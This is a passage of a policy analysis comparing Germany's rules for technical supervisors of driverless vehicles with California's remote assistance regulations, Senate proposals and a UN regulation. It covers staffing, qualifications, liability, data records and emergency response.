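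3. **The supervisor decides.** He or she must assess the manoeuvre, and must release it if the data allow a judgement and the manoeuvre would not endanger road safety.
4. **The robotaxi checks and drives.** It evaluates the traffic around it again, then either passes the lorry by itself or stays where it is.

The German government's memorandum describes an obstacle on a two-lane road with a solid line, where human drivers look out for oncoming traffic and go round one after another. The government expected that driverless vehicles would at first not be able to handle every such situation themselves. The memorandum's other examples are a traffic light stuck on red and a vehicle that has stopped on the hard shoulder but could drive slowly to the next lay-by to let its passengers out.

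The supervisor may also specify a manoeuvre if the manufacturer has provided for this. The vehicle must check the manoeuvre and not perform it if it would endanger anyone. Under the ordinance, the vehicle remains responsible for carrying out any manoeuvre safely, including one it proposed.

The American companies describe the same onboard check, but German law requires it. The check has the same weakness in Germany, because the vehicle checks for danger, not legality. The supervisor's release exists to let the vehicle do something that a traffic rule would normally forbid. If a supervisor wrongly released a maneuver like the pass in the Austin school bus case, a German vehicle might detect no danger and proceed.

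The lorry could cause more trouble in Germany than in San Francisco because of one technical rule. A vehicle without conventional driving controls, such as a shuttle with no steering wheel, can leave a minimal risk condition only when the supervisor initiates it. If the lorry drives away ten seconds after the shuttle enters this condition, the shuttle must still wait for a person. Most of Waymo's requests resolve themselves before anyone answers, but the German rule would prevent that for such a vehicle. A manufacturer could reduce the problem by having the shuttle wait briefly, as it would in a queue, before entering the minimal risk condition.

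### Ready to respond, but not watching

Section 1e requires the vehicle to handle the driving task without constant monitoring by the supervisor. The memorandum calls the supervisor's job an *Evidenzkontrolle*, a check limited to what is evident. The vehicle has to signal a problem visibly, audibly or in some other noticeable way, and the supervisor has to be ready to respond.

The Act covers Level 4 vehicles, and a vehicle would not qualify as Level 4 if its safety depended on someone noticing a hazard on a screen. The memorandum expressly leaves brief, sudden driving problems to the vehicle.

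Section 1f gives the supervisor four duties:

- Assess a proposed manoeuvre and release it if it is safe.
- Deactivate the driving function without delay when the vehicle signals that this is necessary.
- Evaluate the vehicle's signals about its own condition and take any necessary safety measures.
- Contact the passengers immediately when the vehicle enters a minimal risk condition, and take steps to protect traffic. These include making sure that the vehicle does not become an obstacle and, if necessary, making an emergency call.

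Most American companies leave talking to passengers to separate staff. A German keeper could also divide the work, since the supervisor may use helpers.

The technical supervisor can switch off the driving function at any time, but has to do so only when the vehicle signals a need. If a car enters a closed motorway lane without detecting that the lane is closed, it sends no signal, and the supervisor has no duty to discover the mistake.

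Occupants also have the right to deactivate the vehicle, which gives some extra protection when someone is on board. The transport committee added this right after discussions with consumer advocates, and the Bundestag describes it as an emergency stop that should make passengers feel safer.

The vehicle must call the supervisor with "sufficient time in reserve", but neither the Act nor the ordinance gives a figure in seconds. They also set no limit on latency or on how long a vehicle may wait for an answer. This is reasonable for a stationary vehicle, because the right limit depends on where it has stopped, but an authority must then judge whether a keeper's staff answer quickly enough.

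### The answer to the Vienna Convention

Germany created the role of technical supervisor partly to comply with international law. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic assumes that a vehicle has a driver who can stop it if necessary, but a driverless vehicle has nobody on board to do this.

The memorandum relies on a 2018 resolution from the United Nations working group on road safety. The government considers driverless vehicles compatible with the convention if a person can at least deactivate them. That person may be outside the vehicle, at any distance. The technical supervisor's power to deactivate the vehicle meets this condition, but the vehicle must also meet the resolution's other recommendations to be compatible.

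This explains why Germany wanted a responsible human, but not why it chose an engineer. The government reads the convention as requiring only that someone can stop the vehicle. Germany chose to add the requirements for a degree, the manufacturer's training and an investigation of every minimal risk condition, and parliament or the ministry could relax them without reopening the argument about the driver.

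### How many vehicles may one supervisor cover?

The memorandum states that one supervisor may be responsible for several vehicles, as long as he or she can carry out the duties in each individual case, but it does not specify how many. The Free Democrats (FDP), then in opposition, expected the ordinance to set the staffing ratio, but it contains no number either.

The requirement to keep deactivation and release possible "at all times" sets the practical limit. Taken literally, it could forbid any queue. If two robotaxis stopped behind two lorries at the same moment, a single supervisor would have to keep one robotaxi waiting. Even a large pool of supervisors could not rule out such a wait.

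A less literal reading seems better. The Act requires a vehicle to enter a minimal risk condition when its radio link fails, so parliament accepted that a supervisor will sometimes be unable to reach it. It is less serious for a stationary vehicle to wait briefly for a response than to lose contact with its supervisor. On this reading, the keeper has to show that the equipment works and that enough people are on duty, but not that every request gets an instant answer.

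The two powers may also need different treatment, because a robotaxi waiting for permission to pass a lorry has already stopped, while one that needs deactivating may still be moving. A keeper could queue requests for release and send signals about deactivation straight to the next available person.

Authorities can add conditions to an area approval at any time if these are needed to ensure that its requirements are met. A state could presumably use this power to cap the number of vehicles per supervisor. Keepers would then face different ratios in different states, whereas China's 2023 guidelines set one ratio for the whole country. But an authority could raise its cap as the software improves, without waiting for a new law.

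### Who can hold the office?

Section 14 of the ordinance requires the supervisor to have a technical qualification, training from the vehicle's manufacturer, a driving licence for that class of vehicle, and a record that shows reliability.

The technical qualification can be a bachelor's or master's degree, one of the older German engineering diplomas, or a state technician's certificate. It must be in mechanical, vehicle, electrical, aerospace or aircraft engineering. Computer science is not on the list, so a computing degree would not qualify even a programmer who had written driving software.

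To check a candidate's reliability, the authority looks at a certificate of good conduct and records of their driving licence and traffic offences. More than three penalty points disqualify a candidate, while an ordinary driver loses their licence at eight.

The supervisor may use helpers if the keeper agrees. Their requirements are quite different.

| Requirement | Technical supervisor | Helper |
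|---|---|---|
| Education or experience | Engineering degree or technician's certificate | At least three years' work in transport or the motor industry |
| Manufacturer's training | Completed before taking the job, with no fixed interval for repeating it | At least once a year, ending in a practical test with simulated faults |
| Driving licence | Always | Only for driving the vehicle manually or releasing manoeuvres |
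| Points limit | Three | None stated in section 14 |

The rule is less restrictive because a helper with a licence may release manoeuvres. A former bus driver, for example, could answer the robotaxi's request to pass the lorry. A company might then employ a few engineers as supervisors and more helpers for routine requests.

The ordinance is less clear about how closely the engineer has to be involved. It does not specify whether a supervisor must be on duty with the helpers, or how many helpers one supervisor may have. The helpers themselves probably do not have to meet the supervisor's requirements. The ordinance calls them "further suitable" persons, which could suggest that they do, but a separate licence rule for helpers would then be unnecessary.

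Whether a supervisor must always be present makes a large difference to cost. If so, the smallest round-the-clock service needs at least four engineers or technicians on Aurora's shift pattern, not counting cover for holidays and sickness. If helpers can work alone at night, the service might need only one or two engineers or technicians.

### Investigating a stop before ending it

Under section 14, before a stopped vehicle may continue, the supervisor must investigate what triggered the minimal risk condition and whether it was necessary, then document the result.

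The rule makes sense after a fault or collision. It might have helped in the Cruise dragging case, but only if the car had treated its first stop as a minimal risk condition.

The duty to investigate and record a stop is much harder to justify when a parked lorry blocks a robotaxi and the only way forward is across a solid line. The Act also treats this stop as a minimal risk condition, so the supervisor has to record the cause even though they can see it in seconds. If each of 100 robotaxis stopped like this once an hour, and the investigation and note took two minutes, the work would occupy more than three people full time. The ordinance does not prescribe the form of the investigation, so a keeper could shorten it by having software fill in most of the record.

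A stricter procedure applies when the vehicle has a defect. After braking from normal speed, the vehicle moves to its stopping place at walking pace with its hazard lights on. The supervisor or a licensed helper must then drive it manually until the defect has been properly fixed.

Under this ordinance, anyone driving the vehicle manually above walking pace must do so from a seat inside it. At walking pace, the driver may stand outside with a remote control, but no more than six metres away. Manual driving therefore cannot be done from an operations centre, and a keeper needs field staff who can reach a defective vehicle. Germany's separate ordinance on remote driving does not make the technical supervisor a remote driver.

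If the stopped vehicle endangers the safety and flow of traffic, the ordinance requires its removal from the road without delay. The investigation can follow later, using stored data, so an ambulance stuck behind a robotaxi, for example, does not have to wait for the supervisor to complete it.

The ordinance does not define removal, however. It refers to the vehicle being carried away, which suggests a tow truck. For the robotaxi behind the lorry, the quickest remedy would be to approve the manoeuvre past the lorry and let the robotaxi drive off. If an authority insisted on towing, the road would stay blocked for longer. Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, proposed in February 2026 that the government make removal easier.

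### The radio link

The vehicle must have a sufficiently stable radio link to the supervisor, protected against unauthorised access. If the link breaks or an intruder gains access, the vehicle must enter a minimal risk condition by itself. The committee replaced the bill's vaguer phrase "sufficiently secure" with the words "stable" and "protected".

According to the memorandum, a sufficient link includes redundancy, so that the vehicle stays connected to the supervisor if one radio link fails. Using two mobile networks could provide this redundancy. The ordinance also requires encryption based on open, established standards and gives TLS 1.3, which many websites use, as an example.

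These rules require a robotaxi in Germany to stop if it loses all its links, even if it could operate fully without a connection, as Zoox says its own vehicles can.

The rule is cautious for one vehicle but could cause serious trouble for a fleet. If a power cut disabled every mobile network in a district, all the driverless vehicles there would stop and the supervisors could not release them. Vehicles without driving controls could not resume by themselves once the obstacle cleared. The keeper would also have to remove any vehicles that endangered traffic, which might require dozens of field crews at once. Redundant links make this less likely, but two networks can fail together if they depend on the same electricity supply.

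### Who is liable, and who is insured?

The keeper is the main person an injured party can claim against. Under section 7 of the Road Traffic Act, a keeper is liable regardless of fault, whereas a driver's liability under section 18 depends on fault. A 2026 paper by the Bundestag's research service treats these two forms of liability separately. A vehicle in driverless operation has no driver in the legal sense, so nobody is liable as its driver.

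Vehicles that cannot exceed 20 km/h are normally exempt from the keeper's strict liability. Parliament removed this exemption for vehicles in driverless operation in the 2021 Act, because someone injured by a slow shuttle with no driver might otherwise have had no claim under these rules.

According to the memorandum, a supervisor who culpably breaches a duty and causes damage can also be liable for compensation, as in other road accidents. A keeper who delegates the job is normally responsible for the supervisor's fault as well. The Act therefore requires the keeper to buy liability insurance that covers the supervisor.

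If the supervisor releases the pass and the robotaxi hits an oncoming cyclist, the cyclist can claim from the keeper without proving that anyone made a mistake. The supervisor would risk liability for approving the pass without looking at the picture, but probably not after carefully judging that the lane was clear. The vehicle should also have detected the cyclist and not started the pass, so the keeper's insurer might try to recover money from the manufacturer.

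German law partly answers Koopman's objection that remote assistants may share in the driving without a driver's responsibility. It imposes duties of care and insurance, although it does not call the supervisor a driver. It gives less guidance on how to divide the cost of a crash among the supervisor, keeper and manufacturer when all three contributed to it.

A careless supervisor faces little punishment under the ordinance itself. The offences it punishes with fines include operating a vehicle without a permit and failing to hand over documents, but not breaches of section 14. The stronger sanction is against the keeper, who could lose the approval for the operating area.

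### A record of every release

The keeper must store data whenever the supervisor intervenes, including the number and times of released manoeuvres. The KBA can demand these data when it needs them to monitor safe operation, so German authorities can obtain figures that all seven American companies refused to give Senator Markey.

The government wanted them for much the same reason as the senator did. According to the memorandum, a cluster of releases can help the authorities judge a vehicle's performance. The number of releases would also measure human influence better than the raw number of requests.

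The stored data also include the vehicle's position and speed, the latency and bandwidth of its connection, commands sent from outside, and the weather. Under the text printed by the Bundesrat (2021), the upper house, the manufacturer must equip the vehicle so that the keeper can store these data. After an accident, people with legal claims can request the data they need from the keeper.

The list does not include the camera images that the supervisor saw. An investigator could therefore establish that the supervisor approved the pass at 10:04:12 with a delay of 200 milliseconds, but not whether the cyclist was visible on the screen. A keeper might record the screen voluntarily, as May Mobility does, but would have to comply with data protection law.

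The Act allows the KBA to share non-personal data with universities, research institutes and public authorities. Outside researchers could therefore study how often supervisors intervene without relying on a company's own summary. The Act does not require the KBA to publish anything.

### Is the rule too strict?

The FDP supported the 2021 bill but, before the ordinance existed, called for practical rules on the qualifications and staffing of technical supervisors. It argued that proportionate requirements could open the job to bus drivers, whose work driverless vehicles might replace. The ordinance partly does this by providing for helpers, but an experienced bus driver without a technical qualification still cannot be the supervisor.

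The FDP also asked the government to clarify the liability of supervisors. The Greens wanted manufacturers to bear more of the liability, since only they can understand and correct many of the risks in the software. The Christian Democrats replied that the question would always be a matter of insurance. Insurance does protect an injured cyclist, but it does not determine which company has the strongest reason to prevent accidents.

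In its 2026 proposals, the association Bitkom wants easier removal, and it wants the law to let a company serve as technical supervisor and to clarify the phrase "at all times".

The government considered letting an organisation serve as technical supervisor but rejected this because it feared that the organisation's internal arrangements could interfere with the supervisor's duties. When the supervisor is a natural person, a particular individual must assess each manoeuvre, and the authorities can ask for that person's name and qualifications. If a company held the role, the blame for a badly judged release could fall on a department rather than an individual.

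But many of the important decisions are organisational. A manager usually decides how many people work on a Friday night, for example, and a single named supervisor could not have cleared Waymo's queue of requests during the San Francisco power cut.

German law already places part of this duty on the keeper. The original bill required the keeper to fulfil the supervisor's tasks, but the committee changed it so that the keeper must guarantee that someone fulfils them. A company could take formal responsibility for staffing and equipment while a named person remained responsible for each release. This would address much of Bitkom's concern and keep the individual accountability that the government wanted.

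How useful an engineering qualification is depends on the task. Technical knowledge helps a supervisor evaluate fault signals and decide whether a vehicle can move after a breakdown. The ordinance requires manufacturers to supply a manual that helps the supervisor react correctly to faults. When a robotaxi stops behind a parked lorry, the supervisor mainly needs to recognise that the lorry is parked and the lane is clear, and years of driving may be better preparation for that than a degree in aircraft engineering.

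There is little evidence on whether the degree makes supervisors safer. The DLR experiment tested only people with the required qualifications, so the team could not compare them with experienced drivers. A fairly cheap test would be to give the same three street scenes to engineers and bus drivers with equal training. Until someone runs it, the best argument for requiring the degree is caution while the technology is new.

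The government also seems to have planned for small fleets. In 2021 it estimated that commercial keepers and applicants for operating areas would spend about €7 million a year on staff. At an assumed €70,000 per employee, that would pay for 100 people nationwide, including those who maintain and inspect vehicles. A rule that is affordable for a few shuttles could seriously hinder a fleet of thousands of robotaxis, especially if each shift needs its own engineer.

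### Changes in 2026

The Fifth Amending Act of May 2026 revised section 16, on testing, of the ordinance. Under the current text, a test permit normally lasts up to four years, and the KBA must extend it by two years at a time if the conditions still hold and the tests so far give no reason to stop.

During testing, a technical supervisor must be on site and, contrary to the usual rule, monitor the vehicle constantly. Someone on site must also be able to override its driving. According to the memorandum, this override may not be done remotely. In return, the manufacturer does not need approval for a particular operating area and can test more widely.

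A further bill, Bundesrat paper 465/26, would reduce the keeper's inspection duties. At present, someone must take the vehicle for a test drive before service each day and then check its brakes, steering, lights, tyres, chassis, sensors and safety systems. The vehicle also needs a full inspection every 90 days and a separate roadworthiness test every six months.

Inspections affect a fleet's costs as much as supervision does. If each daily check took 30 minutes, 100 robotaxis would need 50 hours of inspection work a day, while one supervisor's desk needs 24 hours, however many vehicles it covers. Relaxing the inspection rules could therefore save a keeper more than relaxing section 14, depending on which checks the final law removed.

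When a company announces a robotaxi service in Germany, a test permit with a supervisor on site does not authorize regular operation with only a distant supervisor. Authorities must notify the KBA of every operating area they approve, but the ordinance does not create a public register of these approvals. It also does not require keepers to publish how many supervisors and helpers they have on duty, so the public cannot work out a service's staffing ratio from the information the ordinance requires.

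## What do other countries' rules and industry standards require?

The United States had no federal standard for remote assistance as of March 2026, but California adopted detailed rules that April. A United Nations regulation on automated driving systems is awaiting final adoption. California and the UN put the main duties on a company, whereas German law also requires a qualified individual.

The table compares California's rules with Germany's.

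| Question | California | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Must a remote person exist? | Yes, at least to answer emergency crews | Yes, to deactivate the vehicle and release manoeuvres |
| Who is responsible? | The manufacturer, which holds the permit | The keeper, plus the supervisor for his or her own duties |
| What qualifications do staff need? | For assistants, a driving licence and training for each type of request | An engineering degree or technician's certificate, a licence and the manufacturer's training |
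| Where may staff sit? | Assistants may work abroad | At any distance, on the government's reading |
| What link must the vehicle have? | One through which it can seek help; the company explains what happens if it fails | A stable, protected one; the vehicle must stop if it fails |
| What must the company record or report? | Mileage, crashes, system failures and some stops | Every intervention, which the KBA can demand to see |

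### Proposals in Washington

In a letter of 31 March 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the remote assistance operations of companies running driverless vehicles on American roads. The same day, he promised a bill that would set standards for latency, reporting, and the location and qualifications of staff, according to his office (2026).

Senator Edward Markey's office argues that a vehicle with nobody behind the wheel needs far more rigorous remote assistance safeguards than one with a human backup. This makes sense, because the backup can brake if a remote assistant gives a wrong answer.

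Senator Edward Markey introduced the AV Safety Data Act in the Senate in January 2026, six months after Representative Kevin Mullin introduced it in the House. According to Markey's office, the bill would make NHTSA require companies to report mileage, unplanned stoppages and certain injuries. If NHTSA published the figures and defined a stoppage clearly, outsiders could work out how often each company's vehicles get stuck per mile.

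Federal reporting already covers crashes. It would miss a mistake like the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin, which caused no crash.

### California's remote drivers and remote assistants

California used to have a single term, "remote operator". The old definition, reproduced in Justia's *California Code of Regulations*, described a person with the proper licence who monitored the vehicle, could talk to its occupants and might also be able to drive it.

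California's new rules distinguish remote drivers from remote assistants. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless vehicles, aligned both definitions with J3016 after companies objected to its earlier wording. The DMV explains the change in its *Final Statement of Reasons*.

Remote drivers face much stricter conditions. Under the California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), the January text of the testing rules, a remote driver needs an individual permit from the DMV and must have held a licence for the previous three years. Applicants must have no more than one violation point on their record and no conviction for driving under the influence in the past ten years. The company must explain how it will prevent fatigue among its remote drivers.

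A remote assistant needs only a valid driving licence and the company's training. The company must certify each assistant for particular types of request and assign them only those types. Waymo already does this, so the rule may change little for Waymo.

The DMV originally proposed permits for assistants too. San Francisco supported this in its comments on the draft, and its transport agency, SFMTA, also wanted remote staff to be available to police investigating a crash. Companies objected that assistants do not perform the driving task. The DMV agreed and added that frequent staff changes would make individual permits a burden.

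The DMV's reasoning is fair about driving records. A clean record is weak evidence that someone can spot a stop arm on a screen, and certification for that specific question is a better test. But with a permit requirement, the state would also have known who was doing the work.

It is not entirely clear how much California now knows about individual remote assistants. The State Assembly committee paper *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) says companies must tell the DMV who their assistants are, but the DMV's own text appears to have replaced this with a duty to keep records of their names, licences and certifications.

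The definitions could also support Koopman's objection that assistants can be drivers. California counts recognising and classifying objects as part of the driving task, and defines a remote driver as anyone who performs any part of that task in real time. Read literally, that might include an assistant who tells a car whether a school bus has its lights on. The DMV does not read its rules this way, since it describes assistants as giving guidance while the vehicle keeps continuous control. If it adopted the literal reading, many assistants would need permits.

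The distinction between remote drivers and assistants also affects working hours. The California State Assembly paper explains that remote drivers of heavy lorries may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour duty period. The testing rules set no such limit for assistants, so the hours rule would not apply to Aurora's specialists, who work 12-hour shifts, as long as they only advise.

If a road closure forces a heavy lorry off its approved route, remote staff also can't rely only on an ordinary mapping app to choose a new one, because such apps don't show which roads are legal for a vehicle of that size and weight. The onboard check may be little help here, because a lorry that can detect a cyclist in its path may still not detect that a bridge two miles ahead has a weight limit.

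### Thirty seconds to reach a person

A 2024 state law, AB 1777, requires companies to give emergency crews a way to reach someone who can deal with a driverless vehicle. Since 1 July 2026, companies have had to run a dedicated telephone line whenever their vehicles are on public roads. Under the DMV's rules, someone with situational awareness of the vehicle must answer within 30 seconds.

Each vehicle also needs a two-way voice device so a firefighter beside it can reach remote staff within 30 seconds. According to the California State Assembly analysis of AB 1777, a remote person must be able to disable the vehicle, let an emergency official move it, or move it as the official directs.

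The word "or" matters for vehicles without a steering wheel, because a police officer could not drive them away. Companies had told the DMV that such vehicles might not be able to comply with a stricter version. The remote assistant may be the only quick way to clear the road, but the onboard check could prevent this. For example, a car that treats a fire hose as an obstacle might not cross it even when a firefighter wants it to.

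During the San Francisco power cut, the city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline 31 times. If all 31 calls had come in one hour and each had taken five minutes, Waymo would have needed seven people on the line to answer about 99% of them within 30 seconds, according to the queueing formula used earlier for assistants. Two people, who would be ample for one call an hour, could not have kept up. A company therefore needs to be able to move trained staff onto the telephones quickly, at the same time as its cars also need help.

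The rule sets no percentage of calls that staff must answer in time. Read literally, it requires them to answer every call in time, which no finite staff can guarantee if enough calls arrive at once. The phrase "at all times" in German law creates the same difficulty.

Emergency officials can also close an area to driverless vehicles by sending companies an electronic message. Companies then have two minutes to direct their fleets to leave or avoid the area, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). This limit applies to sending the instruction, so a car stuck at a junction without working traffic lights could stay there much longer without breaking it. Still, such a message might have helped early in the power cut, when the first traffic lights had failed but Waymo's cars were still moving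 normally.

### Penalties for a blocked road

A firefighter who reaches a remote assistant in 30 seconds may still have to wait for a recovery crew. A newer Californian law, SB 1246, deals with that delay. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, according to SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) reports that the law allows local penalties of up to $10,000 when a driverless vehicle obstructs emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, and requires stronger operator support from 2028. The 40-minute delay that a Waymo car caused an ambulance during the power cut would have passed that threshold. At $30 an hour, $10,000 would pay for staffing one remote assistant's desk around the clock for about two weeks. A single fine is small for a large company, but a night with dozens of long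 obstructions could cost more than the spare staff needed to prevent them.

An earlier version of the bill also provided for local incident technicians, who would go to vehicles that remote staff could not recover. The DMV would have had until July 2028 to publish guidelines on how quickly they should arrive, according to the summary by CalMatters, a Californian news organisation. The 30-second rule does not cover the time technicians take to arrive.

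### Staff in other countries

California's DMV rules do not require remote staff to work in the United States. The DMV told the Assembly committee that it accepts foreign driving licences, so Waymo's assistants in the Philippines meet the licence requirement.

SB 1246 is stricter about remote drivers. Before the governor signed it, the office of Senator Dave Cortese, who wrote the bill, said in *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles* that it would require remote drivers to be based in the United States and hold a US licence.

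If the final law matches that description, it may change nothing at the seven companies Senator Markey questioned, because Waymo says its overseas staff never drive. The rule would mainly stop companies from setting up remote driving abroad in future. That is a reasonable precaution, since a remote driver abroad would face longer delays on every correction, but it would not resolve the dispute over Waymo's assistants in the Philippines.

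The Reason Foundation, an American think tank that favours free markets, opposed the bill. Its *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026) objects to "rigid, prescriptive rules" and prefers standards based on performance. A 30-second limit is a performance standard because it measures the service an emergency crew gets and lets a company choose how to meet it. A rule about where staff work doesn't measure speed or accuracy, but it does determine which country's courts and police can reach a remote driver, which no performance target can do.

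### Which stops count?

California no longer requires companies to report disengagements, meaning each time a test driver or the company switched off the automated driving system for safety reasons or because of a failure. The DMV found that these reports gave little insight into safety because they included precautionary and routine cases.

Companies must now report "vehicle immobilizations" instead, along with mileage and certain system failures. An immobilization occurs when a driverless vehicle stops in an active traffic lane and cannot continue, so someone has to retrieve it, drive it from the scene or drive it remotely. The company must report how long the stop lasted, what staff tried before someone drove the vehicle, whether the vehicle blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of the company's vehicles stopped at the same time.

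These reports would have left out most of what happened in the power cut. The car eventually drove on by itself after nearly all of Waymo's long stops, so those stops would not count as immobilisations. Only the few dozen cars that people had to collect clearly fit the definition.

The definition also treats remote driving and remote advice differently. If two robotaxis are stuck behind double-parked lorries, the company must report an immobilisation for one that a remote driver steers out, but not for one that follows a path drawn by a remote assistant. Both cars blocked the road and needed a person, so the figures will make companies that rely on advice look more independent than companies that drive remotely.

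The DMV could correct this by asking for a record of every stop of more than, say, two minutes in a traffic lane and how it ended. Germany's records of released manoeuvres come closer to measuring dependence on remote staff, although the KBA does not have to publish them.

### Who answers for a violation?

California holds the manufacturer responsible for a driverless vehicle's conduct in traffic. A police officer who sees one break a traffic rule can issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, which must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks the case as dangerous. If a remote assistant in Michigan wrongly told a car in Los Angeles to pass a school bus, the notice would go to the manufacturer, not the assistant.

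The notice carries no fixed penalty, whereas a human driver would get a fine and could eventually lose their licence. The California State Assembly paper points out that nobody sends the DMV a separate copy, so the police may not know whether a company has handed one over. It is also unclear what the DMV will do with the notices it receives.

The DMV does have stronger tools now. It can restrict a company's fleet size, area or hours, or require a person on board. Under the 2018 rules, it could only suspend or revoke a permit, which it rarely did because the step was so drastic.

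### The United Nations regulation

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved a regulation on fully automated driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The regulation belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. It covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks such rules.

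The regulation is not yet final. A notice from the United Nations (2026) shows that the Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July 2026. Member countries have six months from the notice to object, so the regulation cannot count as adopted before late January 2027.

The UNECE regulation requires manufacturers to show, using a safety case and a safety management system, that their systems do not pose an unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety management system is the company's standing procedure for finding and reducing risks.

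An approval under this regulation covers the vehicle and its driving system. A country that recognises the approval would still have to decide whether to license a taxi service, how many people must be on duty and who is liable.

A British proposal from April 2026 shows how remote staff could fit into this approach. The regulation requires a vehicle to detect and respond to instructions from police officers and others who direct traffic, and the proposal concerns guidance on that requirement. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, a manufacturer could meet part of the requirement through remote intervention or by letting the officer drive the vehicle.

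The proposal would let a manufacturer rely on a remote person to interpret an officer's gestures. The vehicle would still have to detect that someone was directing traffic. This is the harder part for remote assistance, because a vehicle that mistakes a police officer for an ordinary pedestrian will not request help with the officer's hand signals.

### Counting a remote person as a safety measure

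California's rules let a company include remote assistance in its safety case, and they specify what it must explain:

- what triggers a request and how long staff take to respond
- what the assistant can see, and how this helps them understand the scene
- the average and maximum latency, and how the company tested that its operations can cope with both
- how it trains its remote staff

This is more than most companies told Senator Markey, because only two of the seven gave a worst-case latency. A company that applies to test driverless vehicles must also tell the DMV how many people will respond when a vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition, where those people are and how long they will take. But the DMV can keep confidential business information out of public records, so outsiders may never see these answers.

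The list leaves out how often assistants give wrong answers. Suppose a fleet sends 10,000 questions a year about school buses, and assistants wrongly answer "no" to one in 1,000. If the cars acted on every wrong answer, they would pass ten buses illegally each year. Evidence of low latency and good training would not reveal this. A safety case that relies on people to recognise school buses should give their measured error rate, the test conditions and the effect of any second check. Zoox includes tacticians' mistakes in its overall estimate of risk, which suggests that companies can do this kind of calculation.

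The DMV does not prescribe a safety standard, because it recognises that no single standard covers automated driving. Companies must name the standards and methods they used and describe their evidence, but they need not submit all of it. The DMV can ask for more evidence and can hire outside experts to review the case, so how demanding the system is will depend on how often it does so.

These rules also draw on voluntary guidance. The DMV says the main elements it requires in a safety case reflect best practices from the industry group AVSC. Companies therefore helped shape the requirements they must now meet. Their involvement has some advantages, since they know the work best, but it may explain why the required elements cover procedures and not error rates.

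TÜV SÜD's 2025 audit checked Waymo's programme against the industry's guidance. It has a similar limitation, because an assistant can follow every recommended procedure and still misread a picture.

### Name a person, license a company or rely on a safety case?

Naming a person, as German law does, makes that person accountable for each decision. This matters most for single decisions with serious consequences, such as letting a car pass a school bus.

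It would have helped less in the power cut, because the company made the decisions that mattered, which were about staffing and software. A regulator that licenses the company can put pressure on the people who make such decisions. California's regulator can now threaten to shrink a fleet or close part of its area, which is less severe than shutting the service down.

The argument for leaving more to the developer is that the technology changes quickly. Waymo's confirmation requests at dark traffic signals were a sensible precaution when its fleet was small, but they contributed to traffic jams as it grew. If a law had required them, Waymo could not have removed them until the law changed. Under a safety case, a company can change its design as long as it can show that the new version is safe, and companies with very different vehicles do not have to follow the same procedure.

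That flexibility is only worth having if a competent reviewer can reject the safety case, because the developer chooses the argument, runs most of the tests and knows far more about the system than the regulator does. Unless a permit depends on it, a safety case is little more than the assurances that all seven companies gave Senator Markey.

The three approaches can be combined. California already requires a safety case from permit applicants, and Germany requires both an approved operating area and a supervisor. California could adopt Germany's requirement to record who released each manoeuvre and when, without requiring remote staff to have an engineering degree. The company would remain responsible for the service, and investigators would know whom to ask about a particular answer given to a vehicle.
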